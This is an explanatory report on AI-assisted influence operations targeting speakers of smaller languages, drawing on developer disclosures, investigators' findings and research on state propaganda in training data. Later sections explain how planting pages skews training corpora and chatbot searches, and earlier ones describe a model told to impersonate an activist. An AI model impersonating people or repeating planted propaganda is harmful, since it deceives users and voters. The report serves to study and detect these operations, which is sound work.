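Baloch's community mostly speaks Balochi or Brahui at home, but the rest of Pakistan would hear about her in Urdu. Many of the other operations also chose a more widely understood language. The three clear cases used English or French to address countries with many low-resource languages. "Stop News", run from Russia, wrote in French about France's and America's role in Africa. "No Bell" wrote for readers in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola from mainly English prompts, with occasional instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager. "Nine—emdash Line" attacked President Marcos in English, although some of those posts may have been meant for readers outside the Philippines.

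"Dark Clark" is probably a fourth case, this time in Spanish. It operated in Bolivia and Peru, where millions of people speak Quechua or Aymara. The Kenyan tweets are probably another. Anthropic does not name their language, but the hashtags, such as #PowerReliefKE, are in English.

The same happens with languages that have much more text than Quechua. One of the Russian state media users, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles, because Sputnik's Moldovan audience reads Russian. A 2024 operation called "Bad Grammar" targeted Ukraine, Moldova and the Baltic states with short political comments on Telegram, which Daily Sabah reports were in Russian and English. The difficulty of writing in Estonian did not protect Estonians who read Russian from that operation.

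A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to prepare scripts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner Group set up in 2017. The country's official languages are French and Sango, and Sango has very little written text. Anthropic does not say which language the scripts were in, but a presenter could read a French script aloud in Sango, in which case it would not matter how well the model writes Sango.

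### The barriers that models did lower

The clearest examples of models helping people across a language barrier involve widely written languages. In "Trolling Stone", a scattered group defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader from Russia who was under arrest in Argentina. Most of the users prompted ChatGPT in Russian, while one in Pakistan, linked to a firm for hire, prompted it in English. ChatGPT gave all of them text in Argentinian Spanish, which they posted as articles and comments on Facebook pages posing as Argentinian news outlets. They also complained about *Rolling Stone Argentina*'s coverage under the magazine's unrelated music posts, where one reader replied in confusion.

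In "Bogus Bylines", ChatGPT made it easier for Iranian operators to write in English. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, as saying that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years ago. The GRU's Syrian site had already used invented journalists. KPBS (2025) reports on another group, which OpenAI tied to China, that posed as journalists and analysts and used ChatGPT to translate its messages from Chinese into English.

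Mistakes reappeared where operators lacked a good model or a competent reader. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) concerns the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. Its promoters told ChatGPT to remove any hint that they were Russian, and OpenAI quotes no mistakes from those posts. But ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website, and one of them called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. An associated Telegram channel that posed as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". In "Stop News", ChatGPT's French was correct, but a video caption, apparently transcribed from the audio, had *ces* where it needed *ses*, so evidently nobody who knew French had checked it.

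The strongest case is an attempt to recruit informants, which is not strictly an influence operation. Anthropic banned a Chinese operator who was looking for informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. The operator spoke no Arabic and, over several days, used Claude to draft messages in the regional dialect, translate the replies as they came in and check the work in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. This check took the place of the native reader whom an outsider normally has to hire, although a model that misjudges a dialect when writing may misjudge it again when checking. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform. Arabic is also far from low-resource, and the operator had material from more than 100 monitored WhatsApp groups.

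Someone who already speaks the language can use a model to impersonate a real person. Operators connected to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, copied an activist's Telegram account. They had Claude read about 8,400 of his posts to learn his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him and let it talk politics with his contacts. Anthropic believes the contacts did not know they were talking to a model. The activist's posts supplied much of the personal detail that a model usually lacks, and his friends had no particular reason to test him. A prominent activist who writes a lot online in a small language may leave a similar archive.

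### Reach came from the account, not the text

Flawless text does not guarantee an audience, and most of these operations never found one. The best evidence of what determines reach comes from "Fish Food", a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

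| | Views | Account's followers |
|---|---|---|
| Most-viewed tweet | Over 150,000 | Over 600,000 |
| Least-viewed tweet | 57 | 827 |

The same model wrote both tweets at the same time, so OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. This natural experiment involved six tweets with different wording. The bigger account also got more views per follower, about one view for every four followers, compared with one for every fifteen. Follower counts therefore may not fully explain the difference, and OpenAI does not know how the tweets got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts. Still, the wording of a tweet is unlikely to account for a 2,600-fold difference in views.

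According to KQED, Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and investigates influence operations for OpenAI, said in 2024 that AI helps operators write more and translate better but does not solve their main problem, which is distribution.

The later operations mostly drew little engagement. LKM Company built about 70 fake news sites, matched them with 70 accounts on X and added more than 250 commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles, most of which got little or no response. "High Five" posted thousands of comments, and none that OpenAI found got more than single-digit replies, likes or shares. The Chinese police reports recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3 per cent, received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts two further Chinese campaigns,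 "Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One.

The more successful operations reached readers through other outlets. The largest Facebook page of "No Bell" had only about 3,000 followers, and three others had almost none. But African news sites carried its articles, many of them under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a Norwegian-trained academic. OpenAI found 53 articles with his byline and no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. "Trolling Stone" also reached Category Four because regional news outlets in Argentina published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts usually got fewer than ten reactions.

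*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished the Iranian journalists' work, and that one of these outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. In the same operation, the journalists' batches of social media comments attracted little attention. Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the widest genuine audiences when state media distributed their content by FM radio, shortwave or television.

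OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) named two operations, "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines", and put Dark Clark in Category Five, higher than any operation OpenAI had disrupted before. The Russians behind Dark Clark ran a Social Research Center in Latin America through a made-up woman called Mia Clark. The centre hired local researchers, who apparently did not know that they were working for Russians. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material.

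One report described a fake email address for a regional education authority in Peru. The operators claimed they used it to trick schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper did cover one such event. A Polish news report on it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, but OpenAI could check this chain in public sources. The forged letter, sent to a few schools, thus spread further than LKM's 8,913 articles.

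OpenAI first rated the "Stop News" operation Category Three because British websites seemed to have signed partnerships with it. It lowered the rating to Two after French government investigators and independent researchers showed that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to those sites.

This suggests that in a small language, a model's better prose helps most where someone with an audience will publish it, such as an overworked newsroom like those in Iceland. None of the published cases tests that idea.

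### A scam with a clear payoff

In February 2026, OpenAI exposed "Date Bait", a romance scam that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers, who very likely worked from Cambodia, bought social media advertisements for a dating service called "Klub Romantis" and aimed them at people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

The advertisements led to a chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT, along with an automated system, continued the conversation. Once a man trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over and gave him a series of tasks that required payment, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit, each costing more than the last. The scammers called the final demand "the kill". In one letter, they asked a victim for 20.5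 million rupiah, roughly $1,200, to correct an invented data error.

OpenAI estimates that the network defrauded hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of men at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

The scam took place in conversations that its targets had chosen to start. Persuasion experiments also found the largest effects under these two conditions. The scammers could tell from each payment which approach was working, whereas a political operator who talks to a stranger for a week may never learn whether the stranger's vote changed. Private conversation is therefore more useful to scammers than to propagandists, which may explain why automated chat appeared in a scam before it appeared in a foreign political campaign in Indonesian. Anthropic (2025) had also reported a romance-scam bot.

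The scam centre still relied on Indonesian-speaking workers, and used ChatGPT to translate between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. This allowed supervisors who could not read Indonesian to follow what the workers said to each victim. A political operation could similarly employ a few speakers of a smaller language without sharing a language with them.

### Why small languages are rare in the reports

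The most likely explanation is that foreign operators seldom need a small language. They mostly want to reach journalists, officials and people who argue about politics on X, and in Ghana or Bolivia those people read English or Spanish. An English-language Ghanaian newspaper would not publish an article in Twi. When an operation does need local speakers, its managers can hire them, as the Russians did in Latin America and the scammers did in Cambodia. The budgets are well above a translator's wages. One Rybar user had ChatGPT edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa, and the user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year.

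This explanation fits domestic operators less well. The person in Gaibandha wanted to reach villagers with limited literacy, which only Bengali could do. Domestic operators have the most reason to use a small language but are the least likely to need a model to write it, so a model helps them by letting them produce more text.

Developers may also fail to notice operations in small languages. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of the harmful activity it finds consists of requests that could be innocent, such as translation. A user who asks for ten political comments in Amharic looks much like any other Ethiopian customer. Developers also depend partly on tips. Meta alerted OpenAI to "No Bell", and a group of researchers called All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to the radio station in Bangui. Few such groups read Amharic or Sango, so fewer tips will come from places where people speak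 them.

Anthropic found the Bengali operation through its own investigations. The operation rotated through 29 accounts and repeatedly sent an identical request for 15 headlines, which looks suspicious in any language. A developer is therefore more likely to miss a careful person who asks for a few translations than an operation that produces thousands of posts. The careful person may do more damage, judging by one forged email in Peru.

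A third possibility is that operators working in small languages use models that nobody monitors. The Chinese law enforcement case shows that refusals alone do not stop a campaign. In October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Within weeks, the same user asked it to polish a report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead with other tools. Those tools, or the people using them, had trouble with Japanese. The campaign's main hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", was awkwardly worded in October and more idiomatic in November. The most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views.

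Operators' use of downloadable models probably explains less of the gap in developers' reports for Amharic than for Japanese. Small downloadable models write worst in the languages with the least text, so an operator who needs Yoruba has more reason than most to pay for a leading commercial model, where the developer can see the prompts. Operators also use commercial models when free ones are available. The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026 used ChatGPT through VPNs to attack American AI, although Chinese models were free to download, and OpenAI could not say why they chose ChatGPT.

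Evidence from social media platforms could distinguish between these explanations. If foreign operators do not need small languages, people who search the platforms in those languages should find little machine-written propaganda from abroad. If developers are missing campaigns, or operators are running their own models, they should find campaigns that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported.

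## Operations found by outside investigators

Investigators searching social media have found campaigns missing from the developers' reports, including pro-Russian ones in Romanian and Armenian. In the best-documented cases, though, the people producing the material already knew the language. They were local activists, party supporters, or local recruits paid from abroad. Clear cases of outsiders using software to write a language they did not know are rare. One is an Irish-language news site belonging to Pravda, a pro-Russian network that publishes the same material in dozens of languages.

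### How outsiders recognise AI

Journalists, academics, fact-checkers and government agencies, unlike AI developers, mostly see only what gets posted. Their firmest evidence of AI use often comes from operators' mistakes. After the journalism network Forbidden Stories published an investigation of Rwanda's government in May 2024, hundreds of accounts on X flooded the discussion. Some of their posts contained the operators' instructions to ChatGPT, as Morgan Wack of Clemson University explains in *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (The Conversation, 2024). Leftover instructions come close to proving that a model wrote the post they appear in, but they do not show how many of the other posts it wrote.

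Wack's team identified the rest by their repetition. The network varied its wording instead of pasting identical text, but nearly every post was one or two sentences and a hashtag, and hundreds gave the same information. Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, describes later posts that began with a stray number, apparently copied from a list that a model had written. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) explains that a model writing thousands of versions of a tweet starts to repeat itself because there are only so many ways to make one point in a tweet.

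Repetition is weaker evidence than leftover instructions, because a team of people working from the same brief would also sound alike. It also takes many posts to detect. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, used simple search rules to find 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to run on ChatGPT, then checked them by hand. An operator who deletes leftover instructions and posts ten comments a week would probably escape such a search. Software for recognising machine-written text is not much help either. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of detection on Telegram, notes that such software has limited reliability on short posts in several languages.

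Video and audio carry more clues of AI generation than text does. *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova's Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes TikTok videos that still carried the watermark of D-ID, a company that makes AI avatars. In Bangladesh, Md. Touhidul Islam of the research outlet Dismislab noticed that the scene in some campaign videos changed every eight seconds, the length of clips from Google's Veo 3 video generator.

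In May 2025, AFP's fact-checkers examined a video in which an Ethiopian politician, Adanech Abiebe, seemed to be speaking Amharic. Her lips barely moved during one phrase, and the accent was wrong, which only someone who knew Amharic would have noticed. Detection software put the probability that the audio was artificial above 99 per cent, but that figure is the software's own estimate, not a measure of its accuracy on Amharic.

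Infiltration gives stronger evidence of how operators work. *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (Marocico and Mirodan, 2025) reports that an undercover BBC journalist joined a network in Moldova whose trainers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT. This leaves little doubt that the network used AI, but the extent of its use is unclear. Leaked documents can reveal who ordered a campaign. Reuters drew on internal documents and anonymous Western officials to describe Russia's plans for Armenia's June 2026 election. According to razomua.media's summary, these were second in scale only to Russia's campaign in Moldova the year before. Evidence of the plans does not show what they achieved.

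Investigators use network analysis to find accounts that behave suspiciously alike, for example by using the same unusual hashtag within minutes of each other. They use website forensics to find technical traits shared by supposedly independent sites. These methods can show that one operator is behind many accounts or sites, but not whether a person or a model wrote the text. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) used this kind of evidence to connect a cluster of Armenian-language sites to Storm-1516, a Russian propaganda group.

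### When investigators cannot read the language

An investigator can compare the technical traits of two Armenian websites without knowing Armenian, but methods that depend on wording are much harder to use across languages. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) tested several automatic measures of coordination and found that differences between languages distorted them. The Russian channel Rybar seemed to have a more varied vocabulary than English channels, partly because Russian words take many endings. It also seemed to share almost no wording with those channels, because a Russian sentence and its English translation have few strings of letters in common.

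*Multilingual Misinformation Pathways in Ethiopia* (Aynalem, 2026) describes claims that pass between Amharic, Oromo, Tigrinya and Somali speakers through translation, code-switching and forwarded screenshots. A program that counts shared phrases would miss most of this spread.

Human readers can follow posts in low-resource languages, but slowly. For a study reported in allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*, seven experts fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English spent four months classifying 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million, and found that knowledge of dialect and slang was crucial. They were looking for harmful content rather than AI-written text, but an investigator looking for odd phrasing needs the same knowledge. Chatbots are a poor substitute in some languages. Dartmouth's *Working to Combat Propaganda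 in Overlooked Languages* (2026) quotes a researcher who found Claude and ChatGPT "essentially nonfunctional" at recognising propaganda in Kinyarwanda, which nearly all Rwandans speak, although models can write it fluently.

Limited data access adds a further bias. Meta's research library leaves out accounts with 1,000 followers or fewer, so it missed 66 of the accounts in the Moldovan and Romanian network that DFRLab was studying. A fake account in a language with 100,000 speakers is much less likely to pass that threshold than one in Romanian.

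Often no one monitors low-resource languages for influence operations. According to Erdocia and Walsh, fact-checkers found the Irish Pravda site through informal contacts, because no system existed to monitor Irish-language news. Erdocia and Walsh also cite election observation in more than fifteen European countries, where monitors concentrated on each state's dominant language. Which cases are known therefore depends heavily on which languages investigators read, so a lack of known cases in a language is weak evidence that operators have not targeted its speakers.

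*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double asymmetry": models that handle an African language badly are less useful to propagandists, but the same shortage of data weakens the tools for detecting propaganda. If models learn to write Kinyarwanda before they learn to recognise propaganda in it, as the Dartmouth result suggests, attackers will benefit before defenders do.

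### Five campaigns

The table lists the best-documented operations targeting speakers of smaller or less-resourced languages. Romanian and Bengali have far more text than Kinyarwanda or Amharic, so there is the least evidence for the languages with the least text.

| Country | Who ran it | Who found it | Evidence of AI | Languages | Volume and reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, 2024–25 | Network linked to the government | Clemson University | ChatGPT instructions left in posts | Mostly English, also French and Kinyarwanda | 464 accounts, over 650,000 posts, little engagement |
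| Bangladesh, 2025–26 | Supporters of rival parties | Dismislab | Scene changes every eight seconds | Bengali | Over 800 videos in 15 days; 70 earlier ones had 23 million views |
| Ethiopia, 2024–26 | Government supporters and their opponents | AFP, Code for Africa | Wrong accent; one creator's own account | Amharic and others | No overall count |
| Moldova, 2024–25 | Russian-speaking managers, local recruits | BBC, *Ziarul de Gardă*, DFRLab | ChatGPT training, D-ID watermark | Romanian, Russian | 253 accounts, 28,708 posts, 55 million views |
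| Armenia, 2025–26 | Storm-1516 | DFRLab and others | AI photos, audio and video in circulation; none for the text | Armenian and others | 45 campaigns; false Russian claims drew 45 million views |

### Governments and parties that already speak the language

The language barrier never protected Rwandans, Bangladeshis or Ethiopians from their own governments and parties, which gained output from AI rather than access.

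*Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes the Rwandan network, which defended President Paul Kagame and harassed his critics. In February 2025 one account posted 40 tweets in 11 minutes about the war in eastern Congo. OpenAI banned the operators after reading the Clemson findings, and saw no post with more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. But the network may not have aimed to persuade individual readers. In the days after the Forbidden Stories investigation appeared, the 464 accounts produced 44 per cent of all tweets with its hashtag, #RwandaClassified, which made the real reporting harder to find.

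The operators were in Rwanda but posted most of the comments in English, probably to reach foreign journalists and people following the Congo war, who cannot read Kinyarwanda. If ChatGPT helped the operators overcome a language barrier, it did so by helping them write fluent English and French.

A similar network appeared before Ghana's December 2024 election. Dimitriadis reports in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation* that NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, found 171 fake accounts using ChatGPT to praise the ruling party on X. The accounts' known hashtags, such as #Bawumia2024 and #Mahamaisaliar, were aimed at readers of English, and so was a separate operation described in OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025). Neither case shows how well models write Twi or Ewe.

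Bangladesh is a better test of AI in a local language because the material was mostly invented people talking. In June 2025, Dismislab reviewed 70 campaign videos in which imaginary rickshaw pullers, fruit sellers and clerics endorsed political parties. According to The Daily Star, many of the videos came from Veo 3, and they averaged about 328,000 views each. By the first half of January 2026, Dismislab had found more than 800 AI videos, and 60 per cent of those on Facebook had no AI label. The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They're AI* describes a page with more than 90,000 followers and seven administrators, all in Bangladesh, which posted fake street interviews supporting the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami.

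Any Bangladeshi party could have made these videos by filming actors on a street, so AI only saved time and money. It is not clear who organised the videos. A Jamaat official told Tamara Yesmin Toma of Dismislab that supporters had made them without an organised campaign. Bangladesh does not prohibit AI in campaigning, but the videos were deceptive because they presented invented people as real voters.

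In Ethiopia, where the government already has a "media army" of officials and paid activists, AI has mostly been used to make images and videos. *AI and visual propaganda are being used to stoke tensions* (Tesfaye and Pohjonen, 2025) describes a wave of them in September 2025 suggesting that landlocked Ethiopia should take the Eritrean port of Assab. For *AI warfare* (2026), Fikru Gemta interviewed one of the creators, a 24-year-old law graduate with more than 87,000 Facebook followers who used free versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. He worked openly, but many commenters seemed to think such images were real. Eritrean-aligned accounts replied with AI videos of Ethiopian troops surrendering.

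Opponents of the Ethiopian government use the same tools, and women have been among the targets. Code for Africa's *TikTok Ethiopia electoral information and political landscape, May 2026* (2026) found AI images and fake videos aimed at three female candidates of the opposition Ezema party, and false claims linking them to the Fano rebels.

A campaign's language is an unreliable guide to whether it is foreign. In May 2026, Sudan accused Ethiopia of involvement in a drone strike on Khartoum airport, and a fabricated infographic supporting the accusation spread in Amharic and Tigrinya. MultiFact Check's *Monthly Report* (2026) traced the graphic almost entirely to Ethiopian accounts, though an observer might have suspected Sudan of using a model to write in Ethiopian languages.

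### Foreign money and local voices

Russia's campaign before Moldova's September 2025 election got around the language barrier by hiring Moldovans. Russian-speaking managers ran training sessions on Telegram, set daily quotas and held an audio call every evening at eight. They promised an undercover BBC reporter 3,000 lei ($170) a month for posts on TikTok and Facebook. DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025) cites the Moldovan newspaper *Ziarul de Gardă*, which counted about 200 of the more senior recruits by August. If all 200 had earned that wage, they would have cost about $34,000 a month, but not all of them were active.

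These recruits could write Romanian or Russian like any other Moldovan, so ChatGPT mainly saved them time. Their trainers told them not to use too much AI, because posts had to feel "organic", and to put each message in their own words while copying the hashtags exactly. The managers deliberately misspelled some hashtags to track how far they spread, so those mistakes were not signs of a foreign writer or a weak model.

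The campaign continued after the vote. Moldpres' *CCSCD findings* summarises a report by a Moldovan government centre on 119 fake TikTok accounts, whose 5,588 posts drew about 50 million views between October and December 2025. The centre calls the content largely AI-generated, but the summary gives no evidence for this, and the centre is not a neutral judge because it is part of a government whose policies were under attack. EDMO's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* describes 128 accounts that left more than 50,000 comments. The two sets of accounts may overlap, so adding the counts could overstate the total.

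Armenia is the case closest to the feared scenario of a foreign power writing in a small language with its own script. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *All operations on Armenia* describes false stories that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan ran brothels and trafficked drugs and organs. Ani Grigoryan, a fact-checker at the Armenian outlet CivilNet, said that some Armenian outlets picked up fake stories because they believed the source was a real news organisation (Taipei Times, 2026).

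Coverage of that kind would put those stories in Category Four by Nimmo's definitions. It also fits the idea that planted stories gain most from newsrooms that republish without checking. But if the fake source posed as a foreign news organisation, Armenian journalists may have translated those stories themselves, in which case the operators would have needed no Armenian for them. The sites that did publish in Armenian could have used a model, a hired Armenian or both. An Armenian fact-checker told DW that AI photos, audio and deepfakes were appearing in the country, but that isn't evidence of who wrote the articles.

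Armenian Prime Minister Pashinyan's side was a foreign power's main target, but it also practiced deception. Newswav's *Fake Pride, masked men and a surge in misinformation* reports that CivilNet traced a Facebook group with almost 100,000 followers to one of Pashinyan's top aides.

### Elections where old methods dominated

Some investigators found mostly older kinds of misinformation, though they had expected a lot of AI material. In *2026 election misinformation trends*, Raso counted 1,185 pieces of political misinformation that nine fact-checking organisations debunked around Bangladesh's February 2026 election. Nearly half concerned the election itself, and AI had generated or altered about 12 per cent of those, or roughly 70. One of the organisations, FactWatch, examined 94 cases in detail. Dhaka Tribune reports that 16 per cent of them involved AI, 31 per cent were invented claims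 with no supporting material, 24 per cent were old or out-of-context material and 21 per cent were fake news graphics.

Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) calls the same election "AI-saturated". Both descriptions can be right, because fact-checkers count each false claim once, however many people see it. A video of a fictional fruit seller praising a party may also contain no claim to check, so hundreds of such videos could circulate without changing the 12 per cent figure.

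The fact-checkers' figures are even less useful for judging whether people are using models to write Bengali. A fact-checker can often show that a photograph is synthetic, but has no reliable way to tell whether ChatGPT drafted a false rumour. Any of FactWatch's invented claims could have come from a model, so twelve per cent is best read as a minimum for AI use.

Cheap methods remain attractive where models write the local language less well. Code for Africa's *Disinformation techniques used during June 2026 election* found AI content in Ethiopia alongside copied-and-pasted text, distorted facts and statements taken out of context. To reuse an old video of a burning village, an outsider needs only a one-line caption in Amharic, and could have paid someone to write one ten years ago.

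Operators do not always use better tools when they are available. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts active in the Japanese-language part of X. Language models write good Japanese, but these accounts posted in Chinese with crude automation and received most of their reactions from each other. X had suspended 96.8 per cent of them when the researchers checked. Many had commercial rather than political purposes, so they are weak evidence about how a determined propagandist would behave.

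Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence of fully autonomous "swarms", networks of AI agents that run influence operations at scale and adapt without close human direction. They describe how AI could make matters worse in Mali, where the army, armed groups and foreign governments compete online, but they do not report an AI campaign that has already happened there. For African countries in conflict, they think the most immediate risk may come from governments and their domestic challengers using AI alongside people who know the local language and politics.

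### What the view counts measure

Most of these investigations count accounts, posts and views. Moldova has 2.4 million people, so 55 million views would be about 23 per inhabitant, but one person can generate many views, a view may last a second, and some viewers were probably in Romania or elsewhere. *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* attributes to NewsGuard a count of 45 million views of false Russian claims about Armenia. Those views came from 11 platforms and eight languages, and nobody has said how many were by Armenians.

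Operators can also buy or fake an audience. In the Ghanaian operation that OpenAI disclosed, one Instagram account had roughly 900,000 followers, but 54 per cent of them also followed the same account about Australian legislation, which suggests that many were not Ghanaian voters.

Evidence of changed opinions is much scarcer. DFRLab says the effectiveness of the Moldovan and Romanian network is difficult to estimate. CheckFirst's *Noise without effect* judges that the Armenian campaign had no effect, but an election result cannot show how people would have voted without the false stories. Schroeder and colleagues cite one survey experiment on a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it began using AI. The researchers detected no loss of credibility among readers. That result concerns whether readers found the articles believable, which is necessary for changing their minds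 but does not show that their minds changed.

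## Propaganda in the training data of smaller languages

An influence operation can also reach people through the chatbots they use. The operator publishes text where AI developers will collect it for training or where chatbots will find it in web searches, and the chatbots then repeat its claims to people who ask about the subject. Leading models already describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with little press freedom, probably in part because they were trained on state-controlled media. There is weaker evidence that foreign propagandists have deliberately produced the same effect. In the largest test in a smaller European language, Latvian, chatbots seldom cited Russian state sources.

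### Why planted text goes further in a small language

A model picks up phrases and opinions from its training text and may later repeat them without naming a source. A chatbot that searches the web reads a few pages while preparing its answer, so a new page can affect answers almost at once, and the chatbot usually links to the pages it used. Magnus Sahlgren, a researcher at AI Sweden, says in Källkritikbyrån's *Så infiltrerar ryska propagandasidor AI-chattbottar i Norden* (2025), a test by Nordic fact-checkers, that outsiders find it hard to tell whether an answer came from training data or a web search.

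Planted text makes up a larger share of the training data when a language has little other text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, analysed about 189 million documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. Suppose 1 per cent of those documents mention NATO, as do 1 per cent of the 200,000 documents in an invented language. If an operator added 10,000 pages about NATO to each, the planted pages would make up about 0.5 per cent of the Chinese documents that mention NATO and about 83 per cent of those in the invented language.

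| | Chinese | Invented small language |
|---|---|---|
| Existing documents | 189 million | 200,000 |
| Planted pages as a share of all documents | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| Existing documents about NATO | 1.9 million | 2,000 |
| Planted pages as a share of documents about NATO | 0.5% | 83% |

In practice the shares would be smaller, because developers remove duplicates and badly written pages. The model would also carry over what it had learned about NATO from English text. Even so, the same effort produces a share about 900 times as large in the small language's text.

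When a chatbot searches the web, the number of planted pages matters less than whether anyone else has covered the subject. Small languages probably have more data voids, or subjects with little reliable coverage, because fewer newsrooms publish in them. But a chatbot can use sources in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, said in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that a chatbot had found and summarised for him a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish. A chatbot could likewise summarise a German fact-check for an Icelandic user, if it searches for one.

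### Chinese state media inside language models

Waight and colleagues asked whether governments influence chatbots they do not regulate. Their *Nature* paper contains six studies, five of them about China. They started with two sets of text that the Chinese state had certainly shaped: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

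The researchers searched CulturaX for documents that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, which is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned a given political leader or institution, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have kept most of the material.

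Because companies do not publish their training data, the researchers tested commercial models for traces of the state texts. They gave GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of those texts and asked them to continue. The models reproduced between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the endings, a rate at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The wording was almost certainly in their training data, though this does not show that it affected the opinions they express.

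To test for an effect, the researchers gave Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese, extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or general web pages. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's Chinese answers about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other texts shifted its answers in the same direction, but less strongly. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while the one trained on 64,000 general web pages still called it an autocratic state.

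This probably overstates the effect on commercial models, because the model was trained on the state articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by their most recent training data. On the other hand, a model trained on hardly any Chinese text is much like a commercial model learning a low-resource language, and 6,400 articles is fewer than the 10,000 pages in the illustration.

The extra training also changed the model's answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese. Cross-lingual transfer can therefore spread propaganda as well as knowledge. A model's answers in Belarusian might pick up a slant from Russian state media in this way, even if no one planted propaganda in Belarusian, but the researchers did not test that pair of languages.

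The researchers then put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When a language model did the judging, larger models showed more of the slant, with figures of 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions to ChatGPT and to two Chinese question-and-answer sites.

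### The 37-country audit

The sixth study looked for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries whose official language has at least 70 per cent of its speakers inside the country, so that one state's media could plausibly dominate the text in that language. They include Iceland, Malta, Estonia, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus roughly 134 questions per country about its leaders, institutions and political system, in English and in the national language. A model acting as judge then compared translated versions of each pair of answers and chose the one that reflected better on the country.

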